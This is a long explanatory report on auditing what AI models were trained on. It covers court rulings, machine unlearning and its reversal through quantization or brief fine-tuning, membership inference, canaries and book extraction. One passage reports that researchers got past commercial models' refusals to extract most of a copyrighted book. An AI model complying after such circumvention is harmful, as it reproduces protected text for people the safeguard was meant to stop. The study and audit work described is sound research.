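On 31 July 2026 the same court found Suno, a company whose model generates music, liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*). A British court had reached the opposite view of an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, so a developer's weights may count as a copy in Munich but not in London.

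Data protection law raises a similar question about personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to say that models always or never contain such data. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if someone using any reasonably likely means would have an insignificant chance both of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of getting it through ordinary queries. The Board gave no figure for "insignificant".

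The Board put the burden of proof on the company. If its documents don't show that it took effective measures, a regulator may conclude that it failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase data or, in some cases, the model. A company that uses someone else's model should also make appropriate checks on how the developer built it. An insurer with EU customers would therefore need to ask about the model's training data even if it supplied none of it.

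Later rulings have not settled the matter. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused an urgent order to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. That September the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names can be personal for a company able to re-identify people but not for one that can't. The case concerned written comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, but if courts apply the same reasoning to model weights, whether weights are personal data could depend on who holds the model and what tools they have.

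### Deleting data from the weights

The *Order on Fair Use* lists the copies that Anthropic made of each book it chose for training. Anthropic copied the file from its library, made a cleaned version, turned that into tokens and, according to the plaintiffs, left a compressed copy in the model. An auditor can search for the first three. Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, but not the models it trained.

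The surest way to remove a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each request is far too expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had not seen the document. However, the model may still retain what it learned and only have stopped showing it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test in which a model unlearned a set of facts unrelated to one another, was retrained on some of them, and was then asked about the others. If the information had been removed, relearning some facts should not have helped with the rest, but the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on them.

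Compressing a model by storing its weights with less precision can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can cancel the change. If a weight goes from 0.537 to 0.531 and the compressed format has steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.5.

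A little further training can also undo unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. An auditor who can only query the model would miss this weakness.

These tests can provide good evidence that unlearning failed, but they can't prove that it worked. Most of them also concern facts or subjects that the model had clearly learned beforehand. A single account of a burglary among billions of documents may never have had a measurable effect on the model, so an auditor checking a developer's claim to have removed it may find no trace of it before or after the claimed removal.

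*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) argues that training with and without a given item can lead to the same weights. The weights alone therefore can't prove, even in principle, that a developer deleted anything, so an auditor has to check the procedure that produced them.

The most practical solution is to keep personal data out of the weights. The claims assistant can look up a customer's policy in a database each time, and the insurer can delete that record like any other. If the data is already in a model, the developer can remove it from the stored datasets, train the next version from scratch without it, and retire the old one. The auditor can check each of these steps, although the data may keep having an effect for a year or more.

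### What the insurer could support today

Suppose the insurer's contract forbids the developer to store its conversations or train on them. The insurer could then support the following.

| Claim | For its own databases | For the rented model | Whose word it relies on for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful source | Yes, from forms and contracts | No; public summaries are too general | The developer's |
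| Permitted use | Yes, from access logs | Only in part, from the contract | The developer's, unless an auditor has checked its training records |
| Customer inputs | Yes, from retention settings and searches | Reasonably well, if an auditor has tested the developer's controls | The developer's and its auditor's |
| Deletion | Yes, including backups once they expire | Only if the conversations never reached training | The developer's |

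A SOC 2 report could strengthen the claim about customer inputs if it covered confidentiality or privacy and the auditor tested both the storage settings and the controls that keep customers' messages out of training. The insurer should also ask the developer to report any court order to keep data.

The contract can include compensation if someone proves that the training data was unlawful. That would protect the insurer financially, but it is not evidence of where the data came from.

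If the customer who reported the burglary asks the insurer to erase her account of it, the insurer can confirm from its own records that it has done so. But all it can truthfully tell her about the model is that the developer has promised not to store her words or train on them, and whether an independent auditor has checked that the developer keeps this promise.

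## Whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on

If a developer won't open its records, an outsider can still use the model's behaviour to test statistically whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. In principle, the insurer could use it to check whether the developer had trained on the insurer's conversations, and an author could check for her book.

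### Loss as a clue

A model tends to predict text it has seen in training more confidently than similar text it hasn't. The usual measure is the loss. If the model gave probability $p_t$ to the $t$-th of a text's $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t.$$

Suppose a customer wrote "He took my grandmother's clock", and the model gave the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01. The average loss per word is about 3.0. If training on the sentence raised each probability by 10% of its value, the loss would fall to about 2.9.

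A low loss on a text is weak evidence by itself that a model was trained on it, because some texts are easy to predict. A model may predict a standard clause about burst pipes better than a poem that appeared several times in its training data. Better tests compare the model with a reference model, a similar one whose training data did not include the text. If only the first model predicts the text unusually well, training on the text is a likely explanation.

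### How weak the signal is

Researchers often score these tests by the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data ranks above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well one of the strongest known tests could detect training texts. They used 128 reference models for each test. When a model had seen each text only once, as is common in large training runs, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model, with about a billion weights, scored 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently placed in one model's training data, 287 had not been there.

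*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on a text once changes a model. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and intermediate copies of its weights. They repeated the last stage of its training, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced a tiny part of the text. To choose what to insert, they grouped documents into 7,814 pairs with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and picked one from each pair at random. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so the researchers had a nearly exact copy of their model without the inserted texts, which an outsider never has.

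After the model read a new document once, each token in it became about 2% more likely on average. A test using the loss alone scored 0.519, barely better than guessing. Using the nearly exact copy as a reference raised the score to 0.767. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the texts left out of training, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted texts. If 20 documents in a pile of 10,000 came from the training data, this test would wrongly flag about 100 and probably find one or none of the 20.

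One text has little effect because the model learns from so many at once. Each adjustment of OLMo's weights in this stage drew on about two million tokens, so a 500-token account of a burglary would be 1/4,000 of the text used for one of nearly 24,000 adjustments. Later adjustments also overwrite earlier ones, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end.

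Repetition makes training text much easier to detect. The test caught 6% of scientific papers after the model had read them once, 41% after four readings and 79% after eight, though the last two figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were also easier to detect, and the test caught 52% of them after one reading, using a separate threshold for that site. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place, so an outsider wouldn't need access to the version from before that training.

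### The missing model

Banaei and colleagues could count false alarms because they knew which texts they had left out. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can do this for a closed commercial model, even with a better test.

An author who accuses a developer has to show that her evidence would be unlikely if the developer were innocent. The false positive rate for her text $x$ is

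$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\big[\text{the test flags } x \;\big|\; \text{the developer trained the model without } x\big].$$

The probability covers all the models that training without $x$ might have produced. To estimate it, she would have to train some of those models and see how often the test flagged her book. She doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and she couldn't afford the computing anyway.

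The argument is weaker for a fully open model. Banaei and colleagues also used a reference model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and it did nearly as well as the exact copy. But the test is most feasible for people who have the training data, and they can simply search that data instead.

### Newer texts and unpublished drafts

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing model by testing texts they know the developer didn't use. The obvious choice is text published after the developer stopped collecting data. If the test flags 1% of these newer texts, its false positive rate might seem to be 1%.

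However, newer articles mention newer events, which alone can make them less predictable to a model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's written output. The test gives the model the first half of a text, asks for the rest many times, and measures how much of the real ending comes back. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.83 at telling old Wikipedia articles from new ones on different subjects. The score fell to 0.55 when the researchers compared old and new versions of the same articles, so most of the apparent success had probably come from differences between the articles.

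Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem but limits the test to texts from those few weeks. The developer may also have last collected a particular website's articles a year before the cut-off, in which case none of the suspected texts from that site would have been in the training data.

Even perfectly matched comparison texts can't establish the false alarm rate for one particular text. Suppose half of the models trained without the author's book would still predict it very well, but no model would predict any of the comparison books that well. The test would raise no false alarms on the comparison books, but it would have a 50% chance of wrongly indicating that the developer trained on the author's book.

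Another idea is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. The two share an author and subject, but the final version is usually more polished. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A test based on the unused draft would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

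An accused company could exploit such weaknesses in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed this earlier with image models. Tests that seemed to have low false positive rates often flagged images the model had not been trained on but that resembled its training images. A company could discredit the test by presenting many of these false positives.

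### Random numbers as evidence

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to randomize part of what someone publishes. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article before putting it online. Later, the newspaper measures the model's loss on the real number and on every other number it could have drawn, and ranks them from lowest loss (most expected) to highest.

Let $X$ be the set of possible numbers, $|X|$ its size, and $x$ the number drawn. If the model learned nothing from $x$, its ranking doesn't depend on the draw. At most $k$ numbers can occupy the top $k$ places, and each number had the same chance, $1/|X|$, of being the one drawn. Therefore

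$$\Pr[x \text{ ranks in the top } k] \le \frac{k}{|X|}.$$

This is true for every model the developer might have trained without the number, so it is also true on average across them. The newspaper doesn't need to know the training data or retrain anything.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the real one ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of this happening without training is at most

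$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The newspaper has to draw the number at random and be able to prove later that it did. It also has to keep the number from spreading, because if another site copies the article and its number, the model may have learned the number there. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the number in the page's code, where a program collecting text will find it but readers won't. The newspaper must also report how many articles it tested, because with 1,000 articles, the chance that at least one number reaches the top 1,000 by luck could be as high as one in a thousand.

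The method doesn't work for articles that are already online without a number, and it needs the model's token probabilities, which some developers don't provide. A model trained on a number only once will rarely rank it in the top millionth, so a newspaper would usually need to repeat the number in many places or combine the results from many articles.

### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads a random preference for certain words across a whole text. A secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. If half of all words are green, 1,000 words from a model not trained on it should contain about 500 green words, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance of finding 580 or more by luck is less than one in a million,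 provided the tester counts repeated phrases only once.

Zhang and colleagues consider this sound for the same reason as the random number. They report that it can work when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. If a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents, one publisher might well supply 5% of them. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 5% is 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has printed. Authors may also object to software changing their words.

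### Long passages from memory

An outsider can also try to make the model reproduce the text. This needs no reference model if the passage is long and unpredictable, unlike a list of consecutive numbers, and the prompt doesn't contain it. A model that wasn't trained on such a passage is extremely unlikely to produce it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had just two equally plausible choices at each token, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible passages, and the chance of a coincidental match after a million prompts would be about one in a billion.

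Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model was trained on a book by getting the model to reproduce it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models a book's opening words and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% and stopped after the first chapter.

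These results are strong evidence that the book's text was in the training data, but they don't show whether it came from a shop, a pirate library or a fan's website. They are also unusual, because the researchers chose mainly books that a 2025 study had found Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. That study had extracted entire books from the open-weight model with a short prompt. Even so, most of the 2026 attempts on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. A little-known author whose book appeared once in the training data would probably recover none of it.

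### Identifiers that were already there

Many web pages already contain random strings, such as the hash of a file a programmer has posted or a cryptocurrency wallet address in a forum question. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use these strings as ready-made canaries. For each real string, they generate 127 fakes in the same format, put each one into the same surrounding text, and rank the real string against them. If the model wasn't trained on the real string, every rank from 1 to 128 is equally likely. They then test whether the ranks of 100 such strings are spread evenly.

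The researchers tried the test on four open models whose training data is public. It detected the training data in all 31 cases and gave no false positives in seven trials on data the models hadn't seen. Seven trials alone are too few to establish a low false positive rate, so confidence in that rate comes mainly from the mathematics.

This largely answers Zhang and colleagues' objection for texts that contain such strings, because a known random process chose each one. The fakes must match the real strings' format exactly. When the researchers deliberately generated poor matches, for instance with the wrong capital letters, the test produced false positives. Copies are a harder problem, because the hash of a popular file may appear on hundreds of pages, so a model can recognise it without having seen the page in question. An auditor should first search the web for each string and discard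 those that appear elsewhere.

The researchers extend the idea to maths problems by treating the numbers as identifiers and generating versions with different numbers. This is less convincing because a person chose the original numbers, and people like numbers that divide neatly. A model might prefer the original for that reason.

Most novels contain no random strings, but the insurer could easily add some to its conversations. Its claims system could give every new claim a random 12-digit reference that appears in the conversation and nowhere public. To check whether the developer trained on a month of conversations, the insurer would compare each reference with nine fakes. Without training, the real one should rank first a tenth of the time, or about 5,000 times in 50,000. The chance of it ranking first 5,250 or more times by luck is about one in 10,000, so the test could detect training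 even if the effect on any single reference was tiny. Scoring all ten versions of each conversation at the usual 1.3 pence would cost about 6,500 pounds, and scoring short excerpts would cost less.

### Combining many weak signals

If the texts contain no random strings, an outsider can still pool weak evidence from many documents. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate, when they used the nearly exact reference model. They needed 87 pairs when they used a publicly available earlier version of the model as the reference.

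Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, offer a more general method. They divide each document into passages, combine several measures of how familiar each passage seems to the model, and give the document a score that a few very familiar passages can raise. They then compare the score with those of $n$ documents known to be outside the training data. If $m$ of those score at least as high, the document's p-value is

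$$p = \frac{1+m}{n+1}.$$

With 99 comparison documents, the lowest possible value is 0.01. A second test compares all the scores in a collection with those of the comparison documents.

In one experiment, half of the scientific papers in each collection came from the training data. The test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100, but the method identified fewer than 10% of the papers that were in the training data. It identified about 75% of medical questions and answers that had been used twice to fine-tune a model. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer trained a model on its journal without being able to tell which articles were used.

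The method's guarantee depends on the comparison documents being exchangeable with the suspected ones: if the model had not been trained on the suspected documents, swapping documents between the two groups would not change the pattern of scores. Niu and colleagues prove that if the real pattern differs from this ideal by at most $\delta$, the false positive rate rises by at most $\delta$. This shows that an outsider would need to know $\delta$, but an outsider testing a closed model cannot measure it, so the proof doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' objection.

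Adding documents can make a false positive more likely when the comparison texts are poorly matched to the suspected ones. If the two sets differ by a fifth of a standard deviation for a reason unrelated to training, the false signal equals one standard error with 25 documents and four with 400. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers that the model had not been trained on also became more predictable, because it had been trained on similar papers. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with posts from the question-and-answer site that were also absent from the training data, the test wrongly reported training in more than 99.9% of trials.

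Someone who controls where texts go can make the groups exchangeable. If the insurer used two developers and randomly chose which one received each conversation, it could later test whether the first developer's model predicts customer messages sent to that developer better than those sent to the other. It should compare only the opening messages, since customers' later messages respond to what each model wrote. A newspaper that publishes everything on the open web can't control which developers receive its texts, so a collection test is more useful to it as grounds for demanding the developer's records than as proof.

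### What a negative result is worth

Outsiders can prove that a developer used a text if the model reproduces a long passage of it from memory, or ranks a random number in it far higher than chance would explain, but no comparable result can prove that the developer left the text out. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a developer trained on a document, and applies the test that catches 3.8% of used documents and wrongly flags 1% of others. A positive result raises that probability to 79%, while a negative result lowers it only to 49.3%.

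Failing to extract a text means even less. Hayes and colleagues' test had correctly identified 713 texts from one model's training data, but the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence. Developers can also weaken these signals, whether through ordinary measures to stop a model from learning particular examples too closely, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found for one leading test, or by altering the training data, as Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?*

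The insurer therefore can't assure the customer that her account of the burglary is not in the model's weights just because a test found no trace of it. The insurer still depends on the developer for that assurance.

### A blind trial

A developer could help settle how far outsiders should trust these tests by withholding some data at random. Before training its next large model, it would pick 200 small collections, such as blogs, journals and forums, and toss a coin to decide whether to include each one. It would publish a cryptographic commitment to the list. Outside teams would then test the model without knowing which collections were included, and would choose their own comparison texts, as they would have to in a real dispute.

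The developer should remove only the collections and leave in other people's writing about them and quotations from them. That would test the Harry Potter objection directly. If a method's stated false positive rate is 5% and about 100 collections were removed, it should wrongly flag about five of them as training data. Fifteen false positives would be good evidence that Zhang and colleagues are right about that method. If several methods stayed near five across different kinds of text, the objection would still be correct in theory but would matter less in practice.

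The trial would also show how many of the included collections each test missed. Some collections should contain random identifiers and some should appear several times, since both make detection easier. If a test found 95 of 100 included collections of a certain kind, a negative result for a similar collection in the same model would be real evidence that the developer hadn't used it. Banaei and colleagues have run a similar experiment on one stage of training for a model with a billion weights. Only the leading developers could afford to repeat it on the models that most people use.
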